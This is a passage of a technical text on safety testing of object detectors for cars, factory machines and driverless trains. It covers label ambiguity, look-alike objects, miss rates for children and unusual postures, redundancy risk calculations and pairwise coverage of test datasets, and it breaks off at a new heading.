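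Contradictory labels limit any detector's test score, even if its output is right. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) examined two independent sets of labels for 5,000 images from LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects. It estimated that the highest possible score on the usual measure for object detection was between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100, and the leading models were already near the top of that range. Unlike the Bayes error, this limit comes partly from careless outlines and overlooked objects, so better labelling would raise it.

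Schwirten and colleagues measure the doubt about each image by asking several people whether it shows a human being. If *u* of *n* people are unsure and a share *s* of the others answer yes, the ambiguity is

α = 1 − (1 − *u*/*n*) × |2*s* − 1|.

Ambiguity is 0 if all labellers answer yes and 1 if their answers split evenly or they are all unsure. If six answer yes, two answer no and two are unsure, it is 0.6. The researchers applied the measure to EuroCity Persons, a large dataset of European street scenes, using a model to predict what labellers would answer. They then trained one detector on all the data and another on only the examples with ambiguity below 0.65.

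The second detector produced fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, especially people partly hidden from view. Schwirten and colleagues count this as better performance overall and recommend removing highly ambiguous examples, especially for safety-critical applications, provided the data remain representative. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the second detector could easily be the worse choice. Their results do not show whether it is, because that depends on how many false alarms the car avoids for each extra person it misses.

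Removing ambiguous examples from the test data is worse, because it improved every score for both detectors without changing either detector. A test team can keep these images and record the labellers' answers as a "soft label", such as 75% person. If tracking, a second sensor or a later image shows what the object was, the team can replace the soft label with the true one. If the object was a person, the test then measures whether the component coped with an ambiguous view of a real person.

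### Testing both events in a pair

The most useful label for a safety test is the response the situation requires. A bus passenger is a real person, but a car need not brake for them. A traffic light on a truck is also real, but no driver should obey it. Ordinary labelling guides can draw distinctions that don't matter for such a test. Schwirten and colleagues describe a common rule under which a cyclist waiting with one foot on the ground is labelled a pedestrian, and a cyclist with both feet on the bike is labelled a rider. Emergency braking has to protect both, although software that predicts their movement may need to distinguish them.

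Many datasets exclude look-alikes from scoring. *CityPersons* (2017) marks posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as "ignore regions", and *WiderPerson* (2019) also marks regions containing such "fake" humans. Benchmarks usually do not count detections in ignore regions as false alarms, so a detector that reports every mannequin as a person can score as well as one that reports none.

Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, instead gave posters and reflections their own class, so that testers can choose whether to count detections of them as false alarms. When they did count them, pictures and reflections were among the main things their best detector mistook for people. Raising the score required for a detection reduced the total number of false alarms but increased the share caused by pictures and reflections. The detector evidently scored some posters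 as high as people, so a stricter threshold was a poor way to remove these false alarms.

A test of look-alikes alone is not enough, because a detector can pass it by ignoring people as well. The test data should include both events in each pair, such as a mannequin and a person in the same doorway, at the same distance and in the same light. If the sensor data contain no difference, the component will respond to both at the same rate, whatever its threshold. Suppose two detectors face 10 people and 990 mannequins, with these invented results:

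| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes for people | 98% | 20% |
| Brakes for mannequins | 97% | 19% |
| Correct responses overall | 4% | 80% |
| Expected cost (needless stop 1, miss 1,000) | 1,160 | 8,188 |

Neither detector can tell people from mannequins. Detector B gets far more responses right, but its total penalty for errors is seven times as high because the vehicle doesn't brake for eight of the ten people. The overall percentage of correct responses doesn't show this, so test engineers should report the braking rates for people and mannequins separately.

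The rates may be nearly equal only because the model failed to learn a difference that is in the data. To check, engineers can retrain the model on more pairs or show the same data to people. If either the retrained model or the people can tell the events apart, the data do contain a difference. If neither can, the case for another sensor or a more cautious response is stronger, though a better model might still find a difference.

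Simulators make it easy to stage pairs of events that look alike. *3CSim* (2024) offers 32 unusual driving scenarios, including a person with a stop sign on their T-shirt and a video advertisement that shows a pedestrian. A tester could put a simulated pedestrian where the advertisement was and run the scenario again. Simulated pairs are less reliable for reflections, because simulating light that bounces several times takes a lot of computing and, according to Ikeda and colleagues, gives physically inaccurate results. A simulated pair may therefore lack a difference that a real lidar would record, or contain one that it would not.

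False alarms also need sorting by cause. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes "ghost detections", which have nothing to do with any pedestrian nearby, from boxes that are the wrong size or slightly out of place, and argues that ghost detections disrupt driving most. Testers could divide ghost detections further into posters, mannequins, reflections and detections with no visible cause, since a thermal camera might prevent false alarms from mannequins but would do little about reflections.

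## Why does variation among objects of one kind matter?

Object variability means differences among objects of one kind, for example in size, posture, clothing or partial concealment. A tall man walking past in a light coat looks very different in an image from a child crouching behind a parked car, though both are people. A detector may report the man every time and often miss the child, so testing it only on people like him would make it look safer than it is.

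### A sphere in place of a person

On factory machines, engineers can check a protective device with standard test pieces instead of people. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission in the IEC 61496 series, covers devices that measure distances with two or more cameras and stop a machine when a person or limb comes too close. It gives a test piece for each part of the body:

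| Part of the body | Test piece |
|---|---|
| Finger | Cylinder, 14 mm in diameter |
| Hand | Cone that widens from 20 to 40 mm over 160 mm |
| Arm | Cone that widens from 40 to 55 mm, then a cylinder, 440 mm long in total |
| Leg | Cone that widens from 50 to 117 mm over 1 metre |
| Whole body | Sphere of up to 200 mm on a thin rod |

The surfaces are grey, black, white or retro-reflective like the strips on high-visibility clothing. The device must detect a test piece anywhere in its detection zone with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which allows about one miss in 3.4 million. Engineers can support this figure without millions of trials by measuring how much the device's position readings scatter and, assuming normally distributed errors, adding a margin of five standard deviations around the zone.

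A sphere can stand for a person here because the device does not have to recognise people. IEC excludes complex classification, and the machine stops for any large enough object in the zone. Detection depends on a few physical properties, such as size and contrast. If the device detects a small object with poor contrast, engineers can reasonably expect it to detect a larger one with better contrast. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2007) already used this approach, before any camera-based device was on the market. Its example was a camera that viewed a fixed pattern and responded when something blocked the view, and its test pieces were circular discs.

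Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, wanted a robot arm to stop for people but keep working when an automated transport vehicle passed, so they needed a detector that could tell the two apart. Learned detection missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in their test images, or 25%. The researchers had deliberately collected difficult images, so this is not the rate to expect in normal work. The people at risk of being missed included a worker bending down to tie a shoe, one carrying a large box and anyone in a full protective suit.

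All of these people are much bigger than a 200 mm sphere. Kurzidem and colleagues attribute the trouble with unusual postures to training data in which people mostly walk or stand upright. Testing with a sphere would not reveal that weakness, since a person detector ought to ignore spheres. Nobody knows in advance which human figure is hardest for a learned detector to detect, so testers have to find out by measuring.

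### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how posture and concealment affect eight detectors, using 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall from the EuroCity Persons recordings. Labels marked 17 points on each body and the direction it faced, and software computed posture from the points. The table gives the differences in miss rate, averaged over the detectors, at a score threshold of 0.25. The average miss rate for all pedestrians was 22.5%.

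| Detectors missed more of the people with | Than of the people with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden hip, knee or ankle | That joint visible | 21.1 |
| A hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist | That joint visible | 12.2 |
| A hidden eye, ear or nose | That point visible | 4.7 |
| Straight legs close together | Legs apart or a bent knee | 6.8 |
| Their side to the camera | Their back to the camera | 6.3 |
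| Their side to the camera | Their front to the camera | 3.0 |
| Straight arms | A bent elbow | 4.9 |

Some of these groups matter a great deal for safety. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together are often waiting at the kerb. A parked car typically hides the lower body, including the knees, so the 21.1 points do not measure the effect of one hidden ankle alone.

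Distance does not explain the differences. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with people more than 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction and most changed little. Rarity does not fully explain the differences either. About three quarters of the people had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. Collecting more images of the smaller group may therefore not help.

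Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, compared groups of people instead of postures. They labelled the age and gender of pedestrians in four sets of street images, used existing skin-tone labels for one of the sets, and ran eight detectors. They left out small and heavily hidden figures. The average miss rates were:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
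| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The difference between children and adults is by far the largest and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported that detectors performed worse on children. A more accurate detector does not necessarily close the gap. Faster R-CNN, one of the best in the study by Li and colleagues, missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children.

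An overall miss rate hides this almost completely, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Faster R-CNN's miss rate across all 20,115 is 5.9%, and it would have risen only to 8.0% if the model had missed every child.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look smaller in the image. If so, a detector will find a child at a shorter distance than an adult. Suppose the detector can only find figures at least 50 pixels tall, and a 1.76-metre adult appears that tall from 70 metres away. A 1.1-metre child reaches 50 pixels only at 44 metres. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 90 km/h needs about 52 metres to stop, so it can stop in time for the adult but not for the child. A higher-resolution camera may help more here than additional training images of children.

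The evidence on skin tone is mixed. In Li and colleagues' study, three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points, and the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed no significant difference. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found some advantage for lighter skin with a different detector and different photographs. The size of the advantage depended on the measure, and one of the two measures showed no significant difference when there were equal numbers of images per skin tone. A developer cannot rely on either result and has to test the detector it intends to use.

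None of these studies reports a miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues list disability among the characteristics that fairness research covers, but they tested only characteristics that were recognisable in driving images. Khoshkdahan and colleagues categorised people by posture, but their categories would usually group wheelchair users with people who are walking, because a seated person has bent knees.

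### Clothing and the standard dummy

The detectors in these studies are research models, whereas a production car also uses tracking, other sensors and its own braking rules. Appearance also has large effects in tests of complete cars, although these tests can't show which component was responsible.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 car models at a dummy that crossed a dark test track. According to Carrier Management, the dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that at 25 mph (40 km/h), the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore the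 reflective strips, which make a person easier for drivers to see.

The dummies in IIHS's standard rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version of that test, but the result did not hold for people in different clothes. The dummy is in effect a test piece, and the machinery specification at least requires a retro-reflective test piece.

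Cars also differ in which pedestrians they have trouble detecting, so a list of hard postures from one detector is a poor guide to another. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, tested the collision warnings of eleven vehicles at 40 km/h. A dummy pedestrian crossed from either side, stood facing away or walked away from the car, by day and at night with low or high beams. Hsu found no pattern common to all the vehicles, and a single vehicle could behave inconsistently when the light or the dummy's orientation changed. Some took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing, whereas Khoshkdahan and colleagues' detectors did worst on people seen from the side, as a crossing pedestrian is. Tracking and path prediction may account for the disagreement, since a warning also depends on whether the car predicts a collision.

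### Kinds of object nobody has listed

A team can test a perception system on children, crouching workers and people in reflective jackets once it has thought of them. It cannot list everything that might lie on a railway track, but it can estimate how often something new will turn up.

The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two counts. If a team has recorded *N* sightings and *N*₁ kinds of object appeared exactly once, then

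share of future sightings that belong to unseen kinds ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

If a team has recorded 2,000 obstacles and seen 40 kinds only once, the estimated chance that the next obstacle will be a new kind is 2%. A sighting picked at random from the 2,000 has a 40 in 2,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to a team that had seen the other 1,999. The next sighting should be new about as often.

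This estimate works only if the sightings are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. If a camera films each obstacle in 30 consecutive images and the team counts each image as a sighting, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero. Records from one line in summer are also weak evidence about another line in winter. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind, because splitting "animal" into species produces more kinds seen once and a higher estimate.

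The detector may still find an object of a new kind. A network trained on cows may well report a bison. The estimate gives the share of encounters for which the team has no direct evidence, and the team still has to decide how the detector is likely to behave in them.

### A risk calculation for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose a way to show that no important kind of obstacle is missing. Their example is a freight train that runs without staff on the open network at up to 120 km/h. They analyse the hazard that the system reports "no obstacle" when there is one. They accept at most one such event in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), reasoning that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

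The assessment relies on statistical tests and on redundancy:

1. **Group the images.** Two obstacle images belong to the same equivalence class if a gradual change leads from one to the other without the network's answer changing on the way. Two pictures of a cow in slightly different light probably share a class. A cow and a fallen tree may not, if every route between them passes through images that the network classifies as clear track.
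2. **Calculate how many images cover every class.** The team draws images at random from a large collection until every class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets somebody must buy to complete a set of coupons.
3. **Look for a missing class.** The team supposes that there is one more class, of obstacles that the network reports as clear track, and assigns it a probability *p*ᵤ. It calculates how many images it would need to draw for this class to appear too. If it draws that many and the class does not appear, it concludes with a stated confidence that the list is complete.
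4. **Combine channels.** A module contains two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either does. Three different modules watch the track, and the train brakes unless all three report that it is clear.

If class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the images, the expected number of draws in step 2 is

E(*X*) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−*p*ᵢ*x*))] d*x*.

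The formula comes from imagining that images arrive at random moments, one per second on average. After *x* seconds, class *i* is still missing with probability e^(−*p*ᵢ*x*). The product is the probability that every class has appeared, and the integral adds up the time during which at least one class is still missing. For 100 equally common classes, the result is about 519 images. If one class makes up one image in 10,000, the expected number is at least 10,000, however common the others are.

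For the risk calculation, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They do not expect either technique to get below 2% at present. Both channels of a module then miss an obstacle with a probability of 0.04² = 0.0016, and all three modules with a probability of 0.0016³. At two obstacles or degraded images a day, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

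about 300 times better than the limit. A single module would not be enough, with a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own figures.)

The paper describes the statistical tests but gives no results from running them. The search for a missing class also needs roughly as many images as counting misses, although Gleirscher and colleagues propose it because counting takes too many images when errors are very rare. Every image in the missing class shows an obstacle that the network classifies as clear track, so each one is a miss, and finding a class with a share of *p*ᵤ takes about 1/*p*ᵤ images on average. The equivalence classes are still useful for checking that the images are varied.

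### What the result depends on

The hazard rate grows with the sixth power of each channel's miss rate, but the margin is so large that channels missing 10% of obstacles would still just meet the limit. An error in either of two assumptions about the obstacles would eliminate the margin. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. Every row except the first uses inputs invented for illustration.

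| Assumption | Probability that all six channels miss | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel independently misses 4% of obstacles | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Each channel independently misses 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One obstacle in ten is hard; each channel misses 40% of the hard ones and no others | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2% of obstacles are of a kind that every channel misses | 0.02 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

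The last row concerns the image collection. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a large database of obstacles on tracks is available and that the team can draw independent samples from it. If the database contains no boulders, no number of draws will produce one, and the list of classes will pass the test as complete. The test therefore checks the network only against the database, and separate evidence is needed that the database represents the obstacles on the railway. A Good–Turing estimate could provide part of that evidence if trains recorded obstacles as they encountered them.

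It would be hard to get the estimate low enough. If every channel missed every obstacle of an unlisted kind, such obstacles alone would reach the limit if they made up about one in 830,000 encounters. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each with two encounters a day, would need more than a year to have 830,000 encounters.

In the third row, the channels do not fail independently. Each still misses 4% of all obstacles, as in the first row, but they now miss the same hard objects. The hazard rate rises by a factor of 100,000, to more than 300 times the limit.

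Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether the two channels are independent. It identifies the pixels that each channel relied on for its answer and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the team must retrain or redesign the network. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object against dark ballast. Fog, snow and sandstorms can also blind both cameras, and the researchers expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train. In the Tesla crashes described earlier, the software that should have detected poor visibility did not do so in time.

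The pedestrian studies provide some evidence against independence. All eight detectors tested by Khoshkdahan and colleagues did worse on people with their legs together, and all eight tested by Li and colleagues did worse on children. These were all neural networks, and many were trained on the same images. A conventional channel may well have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to include one, but the railway design still needs three networks that do not share weaknesses.

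Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only for random hardware faults, so they base certification on UL 4600 instead. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, again uses the freight train as its example and concludes that such trains can be certified today under new standards.

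The same assumption appears when engineers combine successive images from one camera. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.25⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and compare it with their limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They state that the calculation holds only if the images are statistically independent. A worker who crouches for half a minute looks much the same in all nine images, so the images are not independent. The comparison also uses different units, since the first figure is a probability per nine images and the second is a rate per hour. At 20 images a second, an hour contains 8,000 groups of nine. If somebody was in view for the whole hour, even independent errors would produce about 0.03 failures per hour, over 3,000 times the limit. Kurzidem and colleagues add motion detection as a backup, which should help with a crouching worker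 who moves but not with one who keeps still.

Engineers can test independence more directly by running all the channels on the same images and counting the obstacles that several of them miss. In 10,000 images of different obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% should both miss about 16. In the example with hard objects, they would both miss about 160. Six independent channels should almost never all miss the same obstacle in such a test, but with the hard objects, they would all miss about four. Even one such miss would be strong evidence against a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

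## How are targets chosen for a test dataset?

Engineers learn little from counting the obstacles that several detectors miss if the test images contain only obstacles that are easy to detect. Recordings of ordinary driving often have this fault. *Verification of Vulnerable Road User Pre-Crash Scenarios in Vision-Based Safety Applications* (Hsu, 2025) examined a training dataset for pedestrian emergency braking. The dataset showed many people on pavements but very few close in front of the car, and it did not cover snow, fog or smoke.

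Engineers can avoid such gaps by deriving data requirements from a hazardous scenario. A data requirement is a written statement of what a dataset must contain.

### From a scenario to a data requirement

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements for a detector from a requirement on the whole car, which must stop if somebody is using a pedestrian crossing. At 50 metres, the detector must identify people on or near the crossing and place them within 50 cm of their true position. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five.

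The paper gives 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. It assumes the car slows by 20 km/h every second, so braking takes only 3 seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds to decide to brake.

The team then wrote 14 data requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the images show crossings of types found on UK roads, from a camera position like the car's.
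- **Completeness:** they include enough variety in weather, people, distance, concealment and camera wear.
- **Accuracy:** every pedestrian has a correct label, and the box around them includes the whole body.
- **Balance:** no relevant class or feature is under-represented.

JAAD, a public dataset of street videos, did not meet the targets. It had no fog, no running pedestrians, nobody with an umbrella and no British pelican crossings. Most pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 8% for fully visible people 100 to 200 pixels tall, and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall (averaged over a range of false-alarm rates). Distant people look small, so JAAD had the fewest images of the pedestrians that the detector missed most often.

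Even "position" needs a definition. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests recording a pedestrian's position as "their extremity closest to the roadway", so someone with one foot off the kerb counts as being in the road.

### A person crossing at night

The same route works for a person who crosses an ordinary road at night. The details below are invented.

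1. **Name the target.** A car is travelling at 60 km/h on a wet road, and the component reports a person in its path too late. The target is anyone crossing the road, including people in wheelchairs or pushing bicycles. With half a second of delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres to stop, so the component must report the person by about 40 metres.
2. **List the attributes that affect detection or danger.** Light, clothing, the kind of person, concealment and weather affect detection. Distance affects both, but each recording can follow the car's approach from 80 to 20 metres, so distance needs no entry of its own.
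3. **Set their values.** The values should include difficult extremes. For example, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes a UN rule on automated lane keeping under which testers place small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the required field of view.
4. **Decide which combinations must appear.** Here, every pair of values must appear in at least one recording.
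5. **Collect, stage or simulate them.** A test car can record adults under street lamps on public roads. Nobody should send a child in front of a car in fog, so that case needs a dummy or a simulator.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Street lamps, low beam only, high beam only, oncoming glare |
| Clothing | Light, dark, multicoloured, reflective strips |
| Person | Walking adult, child, adult pushing a bicycle, wheelchair user |
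| Hidden part | Nothing, lower body, upper body, one side |
| Weather | Dry, wet road, rain, fog |

An ontology is a structured vocabulary that also records relations between values, such as the rule that a person standing still has no walking direction. Unlike a plain list, it lets software leave out impossible cases. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) use a similar domain model to design test sets in *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets*. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which rules reduce 36 combinations to 34, and lists tools that help generate test sets, such as ACTS and PICT.

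Reporting each attribute separately is not enough because it can hide missing combinations. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses a form to ask for the percentage of data recorded by day and at night, and on dry, wet and snowy roads. Half of a dataset could be recorded at night and half on wet roads, with none recorded on wet roads at night.

### Which combinations must appear?

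Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and requiring all of them quickly becomes impractical. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) requires samples of "each viable combination" of six features for a road-sign detector. Rain, fog and glare have four values each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The source data contain 43 classes of sign and about 52,000 images, but one image of each combination for every class would take 74,304. Some combinations are not viable, but the test would still need more than one image of each of the others to measure an error rate.

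Covering pairs of values takes far fewer recordings. The five night-time attributes form 10 pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairs of values. One recording covers 10 of them, because it has one value for each attribute. Sixteen recordings can therefore cover all 160 if no pair occurs twice. The grid below shows such a set, with each cell giving the person, the hidden part and the weather.

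| | Light clothing | Dark | Multicoloured | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Street lamps** | Adult, nothing, dry | Child, upper body, fog | Bicycle, one side, wet road | Wheelchair, lower body, rain |
| **Low beam** | Child, lower body, wet road | Adult, one side, rain | Wheelchair, upper body, dry | Bicycle, nothing, fog |
| **High beam** | Bicycle, upper body, rain | Wheelchair, nothing, wet road | Adult, lower body, fog | Child, one side, dry |
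| **Glare** | Wheelchair, one side, fog | Bicycle, lower body, dry | Child, nothing, rain | Adult, upper body, wet road |

Sixteen cases chosen at random would cover only about 103 of the 160 pairs on average.

To cover every pair of values, a test set needs at least as many cases as the product of the two longest lists' lengths. This minimum is a useful check on published test sets. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system that operates in a simulator. Its test scenarios vary six attributes of the pedestrian and the car, which gives 2,430 combinations. The developers report covering all pairs with 25 scenarios. But their lists contain six appearances and five crossing angles, which form 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of these. So 25 scenarios are too few unless the team excluded some pairs.

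Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define a general form called *k*-projection coverage. Engineers choose any *k* of the attributes and ignore the rest. Each possible combination of values of those *k* attributes is a cell *c*, which needs *w*_c recordings. If the dataset has *n*_c recordings in that cell, the coverage is

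Σ min(*n*_c, *w*_c) / Σ *w*_c,

summed over every cell for every choice of *k* attributes. Pair coverage is the case where *k* = 2 and each cell needs one recording. When *k* equals the number of attributes, the formula measures full combinations. Experts can also give important values more weight. If dark clothing has a weight of 3 and low beam a weight of 2, the dataset needs 3 × 2 = 6 recordings of dark clothing under low beam.

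*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example with three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which form 21 pairs of values from different categories. An image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain together cover six of these pairs. A third image, of a curvy mud road under cloud, raises the total to nine.

The savings grow with the number of attributes. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 attributes with three values each. There are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 triples, which does not match its own formula.)

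Engineers can use the measure to find out what is missing from existing data. For example, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) first checks whether a set of simulated near mid-air collisions reflects the operational design domain, and adds scenarios where the data are sparse. It checks completeness afterward because the added scenarios change which combinations are present.

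### What pairwise coverage misses

Pairwise testing assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). The 16 night-time cases contain 160 of the 640 possible triples, so a failure that needs specific values of three attributes has a one-in-four chance of being covered. If it needs specific values of all five, the chance is one in 64. None of the 16 cases has a fully visible person pushing a bicycle across a dry road under street lamps, which was the situation in the Tempe crash.

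Some failures involve many attributes. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) describes a method that searches for them by combining words into descriptions and generating an image from each. *ICCV Daily 2023* (RSIP Vision, 2023) reports that this method found one classifier's systematic error on "rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest". A pairwise test set would include an orange minivan and a minivan in front of a snowy forest, but it might not include an orange minivan in front of a snowy forest.

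One remedy is to cover triples as well. In the night-time example, 64 well-chosen cases cover all 640 triples, four times as many cases as pairs need. Adding a few suspicious combinations by hand requires fewer extra cases. Hawkins adds images that combine features known to be hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign.

How engineers divide the attributes also affects what the dataset covers. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of models that answer questions about images. In the night-time list, rain and fog are values of the same attribute, so no recording needs to contain both. Hawkins lists them separately, so even a pairwise test would include heavy rain with thick fog. Both datasets could still reach 100% coverage of pairs.

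Covering a pair of attributes may also reveal little about the pair's effect. Dark clothing under low beam appears only once in the grid, on an adult with one side hidden, in rain. If the detector misses this adult, the tester can't tell which attribute caused the miss. If it finds the adult, it may still miss a child in the same clothes and light. Engineers need repeated recordings in which only one attribute changes at a time to separate these effects.

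### Situation coverage and worn cameras

Situation coverage measures how many kinds of external situation the tests have included, rather than how much of the program's code they have run, as in conventional software testing. Engineers divide the conditions around a robot or vehicle into a grid and count the cells they have tested.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, use such grids to write requirements. Their situations are states of a car's camera, such as a scratched lens or an unstable power supply. They list 22 factors in five groups, give each factor two or three states, and combine the states within each group:

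| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in manufacture | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the car | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row of a grid becomes a condition on an existing performance requirement. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues' detector would have to identify people at 50 metres when the lens is slightly scratched and all other conditions are normal. A test team can then see which images it needs for each requirement.

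Rules about which factors occur together reduce the usage grid from 144 rows to 108. The other four grids still contain every combination of their factors' states. The five grids have 252 rows in total, but no row combines factors from different groups. A scratched lens in low light is therefore missing, although scratches scatter headlight glare and matter most at night. Combining all five grids would give about 81 million situations. Pairwise coverage would be a reasonable compromise, because the 22 factors have only 1,288 pairs of states.

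The study is a position paper with no experiment. Its expert judgements are illustrations, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the question of which situations to test first to later work.

### Choosing targets by danger: PREPER

Grids like these don't give a pedestrian about to be hit priority over a distant one. Engineers can also choose targets by how dangerous the situation is and record the moments before a crash. *PREPER* (Bakker, 2024) describes a public dataset of the same name that takes this approach.

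Yu, Scheidegger and Bakker (2021), in *Safety-driven data labelling platform to enable safe and responsible AI*, report 164 staged tests at the AstaZero track in Sweden. The team chose the scenarios from accident data and official crash-test programmes. In the 71 city tests, cars turned or crossed at a junction, sometimes with a building or another car blocking the view. The other 93 were head-on encounters on straight or curved rural roads. The tests included reference runs in which the cars passed safely, so the dataset can reveal needless warnings as well as missed ones.

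Professional drivers drove real cars at half speed in the city and quarter speed on rural roads, and stopped just before the collision. The researchers then sped up the recordings. The images show real paint and glass, which a dummy car might not reproduce. But a car at quarter speed causes less motion blur and leans less in bends, and speeding up the recording does not restore either effect.

PREPER includes indicators of danger. One, "lateral offset", is the sideways clearance between two oncoming cars, and a negative value means they are on course to collide. A second, "collwarn", converts this clearance into a warning level. In one head-on test, collwarn reached the medium level at about 100 metres and the critical level at about 45 metres, with around one second left to react. It gave no warning in the matching safe run.

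To test a detector, engineers calculate the same indicators from its output and compare them with the reference values. Suppose the true offset is −0.3 metres, but the detector places the oncoming car half a metre too far to the side. The calculated offset is then +0.2 metres, and the warning disappears. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the detector's box and the true box still share 57% of their combined area. Many tests count anything above 50% as a correct detection, so they would miss this error.

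Yu and colleagues demonstrate the indicators on the reference data but do not use them to score a detector. The range of targets is also narrow. SAFER promised a particular focus on vulnerable road users in its project plan, *Safety dataset for training and validation of AI perception functions*. But the public release, announced in SAFER's *PREPER dataset for safety evaluation of AI object perception* (2022), contains 160 sequences, all with two passenger cars, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector finds a person crossing at night.

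Dashcams record real crashes instead of staged ones. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) presents 1,500 clips of collisions, near-collisions and normal driving, labelled by light, weather and type of scene. The labels also mark the earliest moment when a driver should intervene. The clips have natural blur and realistic behaviour, but the researchers could not choose which combinations of attributes occurred.

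### Describing scenes as programs

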